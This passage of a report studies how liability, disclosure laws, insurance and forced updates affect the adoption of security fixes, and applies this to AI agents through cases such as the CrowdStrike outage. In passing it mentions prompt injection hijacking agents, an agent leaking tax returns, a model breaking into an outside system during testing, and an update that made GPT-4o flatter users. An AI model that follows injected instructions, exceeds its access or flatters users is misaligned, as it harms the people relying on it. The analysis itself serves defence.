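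| Policy | Zero-day attacks unlikely | Zero-day attacks common |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor pays for losses | Can increase the vendor's spending on security and total welfare | Ineffective |
| Vendor pays for patching | Paying the full cost can be the best level | Paying part of the cost helps if patching is cheap, but not if it is expensive |
| Government standard | Can be better than either kind of liability | Less effective than sharing patching costs, unless patching is expensive |

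In the short run, before the vendor can improve the software, paying for losses does not increase welfare at all.

*A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, a short paper on the same three policies, is more negative about making the vendor pay for losses, concluding that this mostly reduces welfare. The vendor may invest more in security, but it also raises its price to reduce the number of users who can claim compensation.

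Customers who do not patch will not start just because the vendor is liable for zero-day attacks, since patching costs them as much as before. Requiring the vendor to compensate customers for attacks that come after the patch is released would discourage patching. A customer who expects to lose $100 by leaving a flaw open will pay $80 to patch it. If the vendor has to refund half of any loss, the customer's expected loss falls to $50 and patching is no longer worthwhile.

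The short paper suggests giving a discount to customers who agree to patch, which works because the vendor can verify that they have patched. A similar discount might work for agents. Prompt injection resembles a permanent zero-day attack because attackers can use the weakness while nobody has a complete fix. In the model, paying for losses has the least effect under those conditions. The accountancy firm's safeguard costs $200 a day and saves it only $100, so a discount of just over $100 a day for keeping it on would change the firm's decision. If the vendor runs the agent on its own servers, it can check that human approval is switched on, though not that anyone reads the requests. But $100 a day may be more than the firm pays for the agent.

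### Who pays for an agent's act in December 2026

The European Union is about to make vendors liable for more kinds of harm. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market from that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the harm, not that the manufacturer was careless.

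According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that develops an agent or sells one under its own brand counts as the manufacturer. It is liable for physical injury, psychological harm and the destruction of data not used for work, and it cannot use a contract to avoid paying the victim. The law firm Reed Smith notes that failing to provide security updates can itself make a product defective. This liability gives vendors a reason to release fixes, but does not make customers install them.

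Victims will also find it easier to prove their case. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a court can presume a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence in a form others can understand. Both rules could matter a great deal in cases involving agents, because the vendor often holds the only full record of what an agent did.

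Many states will miss the deadline. In August, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken first steps and five with no known progress. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December.

The new rules leave out financial losses, which are among the most likely harms from an office agent:

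| What happens | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|
| A defect in an agent injures someone or destroys their family photos | The company that made the agent or sold it under its own brand |
| The accountancy firm's agent sends tax returns to a stranger, and clients lose money to fraud | The accountancy firm, if clients can show that it broke its contract or data protection law |
| A bank customer gives an agent their login details, and it loses their money | The customer, according to the US bank JPMorgan Chase |
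| A model breaks into an outside system during a developer's internal test | Unclear in Europe, and the product rules may not apply because nobody has put the model on the market |

On 13 October, JPMorgan warned about customers' losses, according to ActuIA. The bank also began blocking outside agents from its customers' accounts (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*). Blocking them protects the bank more reliably than a right to compensation would, but only an organisation that controls access to something valuable can do it.

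In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to claim for harm caused by someone's fault, but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how debate over the gaps this left, including harm during testing, resumed after the agent incidents of 2026. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament were still split over bringing AI liability rules back.

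For now, liability gives vendors more reason to improve their products than it gives deployers to narrow an agent's permissions. The new directive hardly changes the duties the accountancy firm already had to its clients. In the United States, the FTC's demand for reasonable steps could in principle cover agents too. But the FTC could point to a specific patch that Equifax had failed to install, and it is harder to say which steps are reasonable against a weakness that has no complete fix.

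### Whether breach-notification laws led to updates

A breach-notification law requires a company to tell people when someone has gained access to their personal data. Lawmakers hoped companies would improve their security to avoid the embarrassment, lost customers and lawsuits that could follow disclosure. California passed the first such US law in September 2002, to take effect in July 2003, and by 2018 every state had one.

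*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) used the Internet Archive's server records to test whether California's law had this effect. It measured the age of each company's web server software, in months since the release of the version in use, and compared changes in California with changes elsewhere. For example, if software aged by 3 months at Californian companies and by 3.3 months at other companies over the same period, the law's estimated effect would be to make software 0.3 months newer.

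Companies outside California also had to obey the law if they held data on Californians, which could spoil the comparison. Murciano-Goroff therefore used only businesses with local customers, such as restaurants, grocery shops and nursing homes, and left out the states that border California. A serious Apache flaw in July 2002 had also led many companies to update at once, so Murciano-Goroff analysed only the period after that.

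Some companies hide their version number, so Murciano-Goroff produced three estimates for Apache users:

| Treatment of hidden version numbers | Effect of the law | Reduction in average age |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.33 months newer (10 days) | 1.7% |
| Counted as the newest version | 0.49 months newer (15 days) | 2.7% |
| Counted as average | 0.36 months newer (11 days) | 1.9% |

The average age of the software was about 19 months, so the law made little difference. It had a larger effect on companies with more than 250 employees, whose software was 1.3 to 1.6 months newer than it would otherwise have been. They may have had more to lose from bad publicity, or more staff to do the updates. Busy websites updated only two to five days further ahead than quieter ones.

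The security benefit was probably smaller still. In later data, from 2005 to 2018, doubling the age of a company's software was associated with about 12% higher odds of a publicised hack. The paper gives an 18.5% increase for each extra month, but its calculation uses the logarithm of age, so that figure applies to a 2.7-fold increase in age. Even if software age caused that whole difference in odds, making the software 1.7% newer would lower the odds of a hack by only about 0.3%.

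Publicised hacks were also rare. About one company in 2,500 had one in a given year, so a manager might reasonably have expected never to send a notification.

The study could have missed part of the effect. If companies outside California also improved their security because of the law, the comparison would understate its influence. Businesses such as online shops, which keep more customer data, may have reacted more strongly than restaurants. The study found no significant effect among users of Microsoft's server software, but those servers reveal only their major version, so it could not detect small security updates.

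Researchers disagree about whether notification laws reduced breaches. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* reports no decrease in the number or size of breaches after all 50 states had passed laws. Other researchers have found a decrease, especially at firms that rely on sensitive customer data. The effect is hard to measure because the laws also make companies report breaches they would once have kept quiet, which could hide a real improvement.

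Customers may also do little to punish a company for a breach. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) studied a US retailer that disclosed a breach and found no fall in its revenue. One retailer is not enough to settle the question, but if customers keep buying after a breach, a company has less to fear from disclosing it.

The details of a law can matter more than the general threat of embarrassment. Murciano-Goroff cites a study by Miller and Tucker, who found that firms encrypted more of their data in states that exempted lost encrypted data from notification. With the exemption, a firm that encrypted its data could be sure it would not have to report losing it. Murciano-Goroff also cites a study by Sullivan and Maniff, who found that laws with a cap on penalties worked better against identity theft, possibly because companies report breaches sooner when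 the penalty is limited, so victims can protect themselves earlier. But a cap also reduces the incentive to prevent the breach.

Notification laws already cover some harm from agents. If the accountancy firm's agent sends tax returns to a stranger, the firm may have to tell its clients, just as if a hacker had stolen the returns. A personal data law may not apply if the agent deletes files, sends a false tip or almost leaks something. The firm also can't report a leak until it notices it, and a successful attack on an agent often leaves no sign in the agent's final reply. A law could copy the encryption exemption by reducing the duties of firms that keep full records of their agents' actions and limit what each agent can open.

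### How an insurer can reward patching

Cyber insurance can weaken the incentive to patch because it pays for some of the costs of an attack, such as restoring systems, lost business and claims from customers. Suppose a firm has a 2% chance of a $1 million breach each year if it patches promptly and a 4% chance if it patches late. Without insurance, prompt patching saves the firm an expected $20,000 a year. With a policy that pays everything above the first $50,000, it saves the firm only $1,000, and the insurer saves the other $19,000.

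To restore the incentive, insurers have to find out which customers patch late and charge them more. Insurers ask applicants about their security, and some refuse cover to firms without measures such as multi-factor login. Questionnaires have the same weakness as surveys of deployers, so many insurers also scan their customers' systems over the internet and warn them about dangerous flaws. These warnings resemble the Heartbleed emails, but an insurer can also refuse to renew the policy.

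An insurer can also pay less for attacks that exploit old flaws. Chubb, a large insurer, introduced such a clause in 2021. Customers have 45 days to fix a published flaw. After that, they bear a share of any resulting loss, and that share rises at about three months, six months and a year.

If a flaw has a 0.01% chance each day of causing a $1 million loss, and the customer must bear half of any loss after day 45, leaving the flaw open costs the customer an expected $50 a day from then on. Before day 45, the customer has almost no financial reason to hurry, even though attackers may already be using the flaw. An insurer could instead use CISA's deadlines as a benchmark, which would give customers days to fix the most dangerous flaws and longer for the rest. Either clause works only if investigators can tell which flaw the attackers used.

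### Whether insured firms are safer because of insurance

Coalition, a US cyber insurer that scans its customers' systems, reported in 2023 that customers with an unpatched critical flaw were 33% more likely to make a claim. This supports charging more for late patching, although a firm that leaves a critical flaw open may be careless in other ways too. Coalition has also reported that its customers make far fewer claims than the market average. This could mean that its warnings work, or that it attracts and accepts safer firms.

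Selection alone can produce a large difference in breach rates between insured and uninsured firms. Suppose 100 careful firms each have a 1% chance of a breach and 100 careless firms each have a 3% chance. If 80 of the careful firms and 20 of the careless ones buy insurance, the breach rate is 1.4% among insured firms and 2.6% among the others. Insured firms have 46% fewer breaches, although insurance has not changed anyone's behaviour. If firms instead buy insurance because they know their security is poor, a simple comparison will hide any benefit.

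Independent researchers have been more sceptical than insurers. MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan studied the market in 2021 for the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, and concluded that cyber insurance had not yet improved security as hoped. That conclusion may be out of date, because insurers have since become stricter after heavy losses from ransomware. An insurer could test whether its patch warnings work by sending them first to a random half of its affected customers, as the Heartbleed researchers did with their emails.

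### Insurance for AI agents

Some insurers responded to AI by excluding it from their policies. From January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, which mainly cover injury and property damage. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. With such an exclusion, the accountancy firm would have to pay for its agent's errors itself. This would give the firm more reason to restrict the agent, provided it knew about the exclusion.

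Other companies began selling cover specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, offered policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. AIUC, a US start-up, launched the same year with a standard, AIUC-1, that covers areas including security, safety and reliability. Testers check an agent against the standard, and insurers can use the results to decide whether to cover it and at what price.

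A standard could help where no shared list of unsafe set-ups exists, but a certificate may go out of date quickly. In Anthropic's tests, a stronger attacker raised the attack success rate against the same model from under 3% to over 90%. An insurer would need to repeat the tests often and check that the customer still uses the settings that passed.

Insurance is also hard to price because one attack may work on many agents. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms for $500,000 each, and each has a 0.1% chance of a loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects about one claim a year. But if they all depend on the same attack, there is a 99.9% chance of no claims and a 0.1% chance of claims worth $500 million. The average cost is $500,000 a year in both cases, but in the second the insurer needs a huge reserve, so it may charge much more than the average loss or refuse cover.

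Premium discounts are also limited, because an insurer that breaks even on average cannot take more off the premium than the safeguard saves in expected losses. At a daily risk of 0.02%, that saving is only half the cost of the accountancy firm's safeguard, so the firm would still refuse the safeguard unless it also had to compensate outsiders for at least as much as it loses itself. Insurance can pass the cost of harm to outsiders on to the firm only if the law makes the firm liable for that harm.

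### How large the penalty has to be

Liability, disclosure and insurance can change a decision only if someone can trace the harm to the organisation and put a price on it, and if the resulting penalty is large compared with the cost of the remedy. For a safeguard that prevents every incident, the condition is:

daily risk × chance of tracing the incident × penalty > daily cost of the safeguard − daily loss that the firm avoids for itself

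At the accountancy firm, the right-hand side is $200 − $100 = $100 a day. With a daily risk of 0.02%, the penalty has to exceed:

| Share of incidents that someone traces to the firm | Penalty needed for each traced incident |
|---|---|
| All | $500,000 |
| Half | $1 million |
| One in ten | $5 million |

A penalty matters less for a patch, because patching would soon pay for itself without one. Harm from a missed patch is also easier to trace. At Equifax, investigators had the date of the patch, the alert and the order to install it within 48 hours. If the accountancy firm's agent leaks a tax return, a thief might use it a year later, and the client may never connect the fraud with the firm. Even a client who does may struggle to put a price on the loss of privacy. Requiring deployers to keep their agents' records would raise the chance of tracing an incident, and so reduce the penalty needed.

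Some firms could not pay the penalty. A firm with $1 million in assets would lose no more from a $5 million claim than from a $1 million one, because either would bankrupt it. A government could require such firms to carry insurance, as most countries do for drivers. The insurer would then owe the money, so it would have a reason to check the agent's permissions, as long as it could charge more for a dangerous set-up.

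## Letting the vendor install the fix

Penalties and premiums give an organisation a reason to install a fix, but someone there still has to do it. Sometimes the vendor can install it instead through a forced update, which doesn't wait for the customer's decision. This avoids the approvals and missing reports that delayed patches at the health agency, but it can also spread a vendor's mistake to every customer at once.

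### How a vendor can act

A vendor has four main routes:

- Updates on by default: the vendor installs each update unless the customer has switched this off. As with multi-factor login, many customers never change the default.
- Updates that the customer cannot refuse: Google's Chrome browser originally installed new versions in the background and gave users no setting to stop it.
- Hosted software: the vendor runs the program on its own servers and changes it there.
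- Withdrawal of old versions: the vendor stops supporting an old version or stops it from working.

Ending support for an old version puts much less pressure on users to upgrade than switching it off. Microsoft ended support for Windows XP three years before WannaCry, but NHS trusts were still using it when the attack happened. A vendor that hosts the software can make an old version unavailable on a date it chooses.

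### How much automatic updating helps

*The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) studied 1,593 flaws in ten Windows programs, using five years of data from 8.4 million computers with Symantec's security software. Some of the programs switched from manual to silent updates during that time. The table shows how many days it took half the vulnerable computers to get a patch.

| Program | Silent updates | Manual updates |
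|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 20 | 26 |
| Adobe Reader | 62 | 97 |
| Adobe Flash | 107 | 158 |
| All ten programs | 27 | 41 |

Manual updating took about 1.5 times as long. This ratio is more reliable than the numbers of days. The paper's medians for all users are higher than those in both columns (45 days for the ten programs together), so the two sets of medians must have been calculated differently. The comparison is also not an experiment, since Firefox, Reader and Flash introduced silent updates only in 2012 and other things may have changed by then.

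Chrome, which had automatic updates from its first version, was patched fastest. Half of its vulnerable copies were patched after 15 days, compared with 36 days for Firefox and 79 for Microsoft Word. Exploits appeared a median of 19 days after disclosure, so only Chrome had half of its vulnerable copies patched by then.

Even Chrome's fixes took 246 days to reach 90% of computers. An earlier study found that 97% of Chrome copies were up to date within 21 days, but it counted only copies in use, while Nappa and colleagues also counted unused ones. Unused copies are less dangerous than a browser in daily use, but they still carry some risk. The researchers demonstrated two attacks that made a computer open a forgotten, vulnerable program even though the owner had updated the main one.

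Attentive users can patch faster than an automatic system. On computers with tools for analysing malicious software, half of the vulnerable copies of Adobe Reader were patched within 27 days, compared with 62 days for silent updates. But only 369 of the 8.4 million computers had such tools.

### Comparison with fixes that customers install

Nappa and colleagues also collected results from earlier studies:

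| Software | Who starts the update | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, on computers that use Windows Update | Vendor | 80% received a patch within 24 hours |
| Chrome, copies in use | Vendor | 97% had the new version within 21 days |
| Safari, copies in use | User, after a prompt | 53% had the new version within 21 days |
| Web servers with a 2008 encryption flaw | Owner | About 70% had a fix after six months |
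| Web servers with Heartbleed | Owner | Under half had a fix after three months |

The two server flaws were among the most serious of their time, so low severity cannot explain why owners were slow to fix them. Part of the gap exists because restarting a server interrupts other people's work far more than restarting a browser does. The Windows figure also leaves out computers whose owners had turned off automatic updating, which was common in companies.

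A 2011 flaw affected both Flash and Reader, so comparing the two holds severity constant. Half of the vulnerable copies of Reader had the patch after 152 days, while Flash had not reached half when the study ended. Both programs still relied mainly on users to install updates, so the comparison cannot show the effect of automation, but it suggests that the way a patch reaches users can matter as much as how dangerous the flaw is.

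The Windows study provides the best evidence for defaults. Fewer than 5% of users had every earlier patch before Microsoft turned automatic updates on by default, and 90% did afterwards.

### Companies that keep their own schedule

Many companies let Windows install updates automatically but decide when this happens. Microsoft has tried to shorten the delay with hotpatching, which installs a security fix without restarting the computer. *Securing devices faster with hotpatch updates on by default* (Tulip, 2026) gives how long four large companies took to patch 90% of their devices. The time fell from 6 days to 3 at one company, from 19 to 7 at another, and from 25 and 27 days to about two weeks at the two largest.

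According to Microsoft, none of the four companies changed its update policies, so the improvement probably came from no longer waiting for employees to restart. Restarts had been a minor cause of delay at the health agency, but that study covered servers, where nobody could put off a restart prompt. Microsoft chose the four companies and sells the service, so the average customer may well gain less.

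In May 2026, Microsoft made hotpatching the default for eligible devices in Windows Autopatch, its managed update service. Customers can opt out, according to Microsoft's *Windows Autopatch is enabling hotpatch updates by default* (2026). A company can therefore still delay a patch, but it has to decide to do so.

### How a staged rollout works

A staged rollout eases the trade-off between patching quickly and avoiding faulty patches, which Dumitraș (2015), one of Nappa's co-authors, also describes. Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024) calls gradual release a core principle of safe updating. A typical rollout works like this:

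1. The vendor installs the update on its own machines.
2. It sends the update to a small share of customers' machines, such as 1%.
3. It waits and watches for crashes, errors and machines that have stopped reporting.
4. If all is well, it extends the update to 10% of machines, waits again, and then sends it to everyone.
5. If something goes wrong, it pauses the rollout and returns the affected machines to the previous version.

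This also solves the free-riding problem, because the vendor decides who goes first.

Each pause leaves most customers exposed for longer. With stages of 1%, 10% and 100%, 9% of customers wait for one pause and 90% wait for two, so the average wait is 1.89 pauses. Suppose, as before, that a breach costs $100,000, a failed patch costs $10,000, and the update has a 0.5% chance of breaking something. Sending it to everyone at once would then cost each customer an expected $50 in failures. If the first stage reveals any fault, a staged rollout saves $49.50 of that. The extra risk of a breach costs:

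| Length of each pause | At 0.01% daily risk | At 0.1% daily risk |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | $3 | $32 |
| 1 day | $19 | $189 |
| 1 week | $132 | $1,323 |

A one-day pause is worthwhile at the lower risk. At the higher risk, the vendor should move to the next stage within about six hours.

The first stage has to be large enough to reveal a rare fault. If an update crashes one machine in 10,000, a trial on 1,000 machines has about a 10% chance of producing any crashes. A fault that crashes almost every machine would show up in a trial on ten machines.

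### The CrowdStrike outage

The security company CrowdStrike sells a program called Falcon, which watches computers for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, where one error can crash the whole computer. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out new detection rules for Windows machines. It withdrew them 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

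CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the error. Rules of this type had 21 fields to compare with activity on the computer, but Falcon supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules, and those used in testing, accepted anything in the last field, so Falcon never needed the missing value. One of the new rules required a specific value there, so Falcon tried to read a twenty-first value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

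Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services. Withdrawing the rules did not fix computers that had already crashed, and staff had to repair many by hand. The update had been available for little more than an hour. By 29 July, ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were back online.

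Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated the direct losses of the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. The outage hit 125 of them, at an average cost of $44 million. Airlines lost the most per company ($143 million), while healthcare companies lost the most in total ($1.9 billion). Parametrix, which sells insurance against such outages, expected insurers to cover no more than 10% to 20% of the $5.4 billion. Fortune (2024) reported estimates of all insured losses ranging from $300 million to $1.5 billion.

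Cautious customers had no way to avoid the faulty rules. They could set the Falcon program to stay one or two versions behind, but the setting did not apply to detection rules, which CrowdStrike updated separately to respond quickly to new attacks. Channel Futures' *Global IT Outage Impacts 8.5 Million Devices* quotes Albert Sessa, an IT support worker at Trane Technologies, who asked why any company could push updates to so many PCs and said, "We don't let Microsoft do that at a corporate level."

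CrowdStrike already released new versions of Falcon in stages, but it sent new rules to everyone at once. If it had sent the rules to 1% of these machines first and waited two hours, it would probably have caught the error after about 85,000 crashes instead of 8.5 million. The outage is a much stronger argument against updating everyone at once than against automatic updates in general.

CrowdStrike now releases its rules in stages too. Customers can set different schedules for test machines, office computers and critical systems, according to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025). They can also lock a machine to a particular set of rules. The lock protects them from the next faulty update, but a customer who forgets to remove it will have outdated protection, so some of the old patch delay may return.

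Microsoft changed its requirements for other security companies as well. In *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), Microsoft says its partners must release updates gradually and monitor the results. It also introduced a way to repair computers remotely when they cannot start. This feature is on by default in the home edition of Windows 11, but company administrators have to enable it.

### Charging for the right to refuse updates

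The proposal by August and colleagues to charge more for control over patching than for automatic updates leaves each customer with three options:

- Patching by hand: the full price plus the cost of testing and installing patches.
- Staying unpatched: the full price plus expected losses from attacks, which grow with the share of users who are unpatched.
- Automatic updating: the lower price plus some inconvenience and expected losses from faulty updates.

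Customers who value the software most usually pay full price and patch by hand, because a faulty update would cause them large losses. Many customers who value it less would otherwise leave it unpatched, and the discount persuades some of them to accept automatic updates.

Total losses can fall because an unpatched user also puts others at risk. In the earlier example with free software, patching costs $80 and 40% of users are unpatched. A user who values the software at $300 then expects to lose $60 to attacks and adds about $40 to other users' losses. If automatic updating costs each user $40 in inconvenience plus 10% of the software's value in faults, it costs this user $70. The user therefore prefers to stay unpatched, although automatic updating would reduce the total loss from $100 to $70. A price difference of just over $10 in favour of automatic updating would change the decision.

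A larger difference is not always better. If everyone keeps using the software, the results are:

| Price difference | Unpatched | Automatic | Patched by hand | Average cost of attacks, patching and faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40% | 0% | 60% | $64.00 |
| $10 | 36% | 14% | 50% | $63.40 |
| $20 | 32% | 28% | 40% | $64.30 |

The discount also attracts users who would otherwise patch carefully by hand. A user who values the software at $550 would save $20 on the price by switching, but would bear $95 in inconvenience and faults instead of $80 for patching. With a $20 discount, these switches cost more than the reduction in attacks saves.

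Welfare can also rise or fall in August and colleagues' full model. It can fall, as described earlier, but it rises when attacks are a serious threat and automatic updating is so troublesome that nobody would choose it without a discount. Losses from attacks can rise even while the number of unpatched users falls, because the users who pay to stay unpatched may have more to lose.

*Designing User Incentives For Cybersecurity* answers the objection that people should control their own computers. The article points out that many US states require vaccinations for schoolchildren and emissions tests for cars, and that its proposal is milder because anyone can pay to keep control. It also warns that attackers might look for more zero-day flaws if fewer computers stayed unpatched. The proposal is less useful for hosted software, where the customer has no patching decision to sell.

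### What the vendor of an agent can change

Many AI agents depend on a model that runs on the vendor's servers, so the vendor can change an important part of the agent without asking anyone. In December 2025, for example, OpenAI gave the agent in its Atlas browser a newly trained model and stronger safeguards after its own automated attacker found a new kind of prompt injection. Deployers of such products do not have to schedule a restart or approve a patch.

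| Part of the agent | Can the vendor change it centrally? |
|---|---|
| Model on the vendor's servers | Yes |
| Filters that scan incoming text or block actions | Yes, if they run on the vendor's servers |
| Browser or desktop program | Yes, if it updates itself |
| Default settings | Yes for new customers; for existing ones, it may have to override their choices |
| Permissions that the deployer has granted | Only by removing or restricting a feature for everyone |
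| Passwords and keys for other services | No; the deployer or the other service has to replace them |
| Tools that other companies run | No |
| Self-hosted software and downloaded models | No; the vendor can only publish a new version |

At the accountancy firm, the vendor could make every agent ask for confirmation before it emails a new address, but the vendor could not work out which employee should have access to which client's folder. If the agent had already leaked a password, a thief could still use it after the model was updated.

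Owners of self-hosted agents, such as those on n8n or OpenClaw, still have to install each fix themselves. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to correct because the vendor may not know who has a copy.

### Pinned versions and retired models

Developers who build agents on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models can often request a dated version instead of the latest one, which is called pinning. Pinning gives them time to test a new model before switching, but it also brings back patch delay. A developer who pins an older model keeps its weaknesses, including any that make it easier to hijack.

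Retirement limits how long customers can keep using an old model. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to the model fail once it is retired. It announced Claude Opus 3's retirement on 30 June 2025 and retired it on 5 January 2026, so customers had 189 days to move. CISA cannot enforce its deadlines nearly as well, because it cannot switch off an agency's unpatched server. But vendors often retire models to free computing capacity, so the date may have little to do with how dangerous the old model is.

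Users of a finished product may get much less notice. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it immediately removed GPT-4o from the choices in ChatGPT. After complaints, it restored the older model for paying users within days. It removed GPT-4o again in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

### When an update breaks a tested process

Suppose the accountancy firm tests its agent on 500 old emails before letting it file attachments. The vendor then updates the model to guard more strictly against instructions in documents. The agent starts to skip tax forms that contain the words "return this page to", and nobody notices until a filing deadline has passed. The update may have made the agent safer overall, but the firm's test results no longer apply to the agent it is using.

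Losses of this kind can be large. August and colleagues cite QuadrigaCX, a cryptocurrency exchange that lost $14 million because its process for transferring funds was incompatible with a software update. Testing every change is expensive too. If a full test costs the firm $1,000 and the vendor changes the model every month, the firm spends $12,000 a year on testing, even though the vendor describes the updates as free.

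A staged rollout may not catch such problems, because a worse answer is harder to detect than a crash. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. The company's standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had given good results, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. This was easier than repairing millions of crashed computers, but withdrawing a faulty update to an agent would not undo what the agent had already done, such as sending emails.

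Pinning does not guarantee that an agent stays the same either. In August 2025, a fault at Anthropic sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a different version of the model. In the worst hour it affected 16% of requests. Customers who had pinned a dated version could still get worse answers, because the fault was in the vendor's servers, not the model.

As a compromise, the vendor could update its filters quickly and let customers postpone changes to the model for a limited time. Customers would then get protection against a new attack within hours or days and have a month or two to repeat their tests. CrowdStrike used a similar system in 2024, updating its program slowly and its rules quickly, and a rule update caused the outage. A filter that wrongly blocks every outgoing email could stop thousands of firms' agents at once, so the vendor needs to release even urgent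 changes to a few customers first and be able to reverse them quickly.

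## Working out a forecast for three agent safeguards

Recorded adoption rates differ widely between forced updates, ordinary patches and two-factor login, so a forecaster's main choice is which of the three to start from.

An invented wholesaler of building supplies has 600 employees and 40 AI agents. Twenty agents answer customers' email, 12 write code for the online shop and 8 process invoices. All of them run in one vendor's program, which normally updates itself. Staff have switched off automatic updating for 10 agents because an update once broke the matching of invoices to orders. Twelve agents have no owner, meaning no employee is responsible for them.

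The procedure is the same for each safeguard:

1. Choose the event that starts the clock, and a test of whether an agent has the safeguard.
2. Choose a reference case: a forced update, a patch that customers install, or a control with a recurring cost.
3. Take a starting curve from published figures for that case.
4. Adjust it for ownership, recurring cost and staff capacity.
5. Add the effect of one intervention.
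6. Give a range for days 30, 90 and 365, and name an observation that would show it to be wrong.

The percentages below are shares of agents across a large group of firms like the wholesaler, so one unusual firm would not refute them. Every adjustment in steps 4 and 5 is a judgement that someone who knows the firm could improve.

### A security update from the vendor

The clock starts when the vendor releases the update, and an agent counts as updated once it runs the new version. Agents that staff have shut down are dropped from the count.

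The reference case for the 30 self-updating agents is a forced update, and Chrome's 97% within 21 days gives the starting rate. The other 10 agents are like machines that customers patch themselves, and two curves are available for those. Qualys's 2025 curve gives 65% patched by day 28, 79% by day 91 and 91% by day 364. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) uses a slower curve, on which half the patches are in place after about 100 days:

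share patched after t days = 1 − e^(−t/144)

This gives 19%, 46% and 92% on the three forecast dates. Qualys's curve is probably too fast here, because it starts at the KEV listing and not at the patch's release. On day 30, the estimates for all 40 agents are:

- Low: 0.75 × 97% + 0.25 × 19% = about 77%
- High: 0.75 × 97% + 0.25 × 65% = 89%

| Vendor update | Day 30 | Day 90 | Day 365 |
|---|---|---|---|
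| Starting curve | 77–89% | 84–93% | 96% |
| Ownership: nobody updates two of the 10 agents (judgement) | −1 to −3 | −2 to −4 | −5 |
| Recurring cost (judgement) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Staff capacity: a busy month-end (judgement) | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| Extra uncertainty, as the two curves agree only by chance (judgement) | 0 | 0 | ±3 |
| **Forecast** | **73–83%** | **81–88%** | **88–94%** |
| Forecast if the vendor blocks the old version on day 60 (judgement) | 73–83% | 95–99% | 97–99% |

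Blocking the old version has a large effect because staff must then update the remaining agents or do without them. The last row allows for the few customers who negotiate an extension.

The forecast for self-updating agents is wrong if fewer than 85% of them have the new version on day 30. Firefox reached that share within 21 days, according to Internet News' *Google Chrome wins browser updating race* (2009). The forecast for the block is wrong if more than 10% of running agents still use the old version on day 90.

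### A cut in the agents' permissions

A permission cut has no release date, so the delay can be measured from the day the security manager sends each team a list of permissions its agents don't need.

An agent counts only if the system blocks its attempts to do something forbidden, such as opening the payroll folder. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) points out that a permission interface is useful only when it changes what the agent finally does. Suppose that six of the 40 agents (15%) pass this test on day 0.

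Cutting an agent's permissions takes effort once but may make the agent less useful from then on, so the reference case is a control with an ongoing drawback. IMDSv2, a setting in Amazon's cloud that makes it harder to steal a server's credentials, is one such control with a measured record. Amazon introduced it in 2019, and for years owners had to enforce it server by server. Datadog Security Labs, part of a cloud monitoring company, found that as many as 93% of servers did not enforce it in September 2022. Tafani-Dereeper's *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* puts the share that did at 21% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and about half in 2025.

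Enforcement therefore rose by two or three percentage points a year at first, and later by 11 to 18. The curve would have been flatter under the adopt-now-or-never calculation. New servers that start with the setting on may explain part of the rise, since Tafani-Dereeper reports that older ones lag. For the wholesaler, the starting curve is a rise of 2 to 18 points a year, spread evenly.

| Permission cut | Day 30 | Day 90 | Day 365 |
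|---|---|---|---|
| Starting curve | 15–16% | 15–19% | 17–33% |
| Ownership: no cuts for the 12 agents without an owner (judgement) | 0 | 0 to −1 | −1 to −5 |
| Recurring cost: teams restore permissions they miss (judgement) | 0 | 0 | −1 to −3 |
| Staff capacity (judgement) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Forecast** | **15–16%** | **15–18%** | **15–25%** |
| Effect of a binding deadline on day 90 (judgement) | 0 to +2 | +5 to +15 | +5 to +15 |
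| **Forecast with the deadline** | **15–18%** | **20–33%** | **20–40%** |

The wholesaler has better records than many organisations. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, only 15% of respondents said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. In other survey results from the alliance, only 18% based an agent's access on the agent's own permissions. If an agent runs on an employee's account, narrowing its access also restricts the employee, so the agent first needs its own account.

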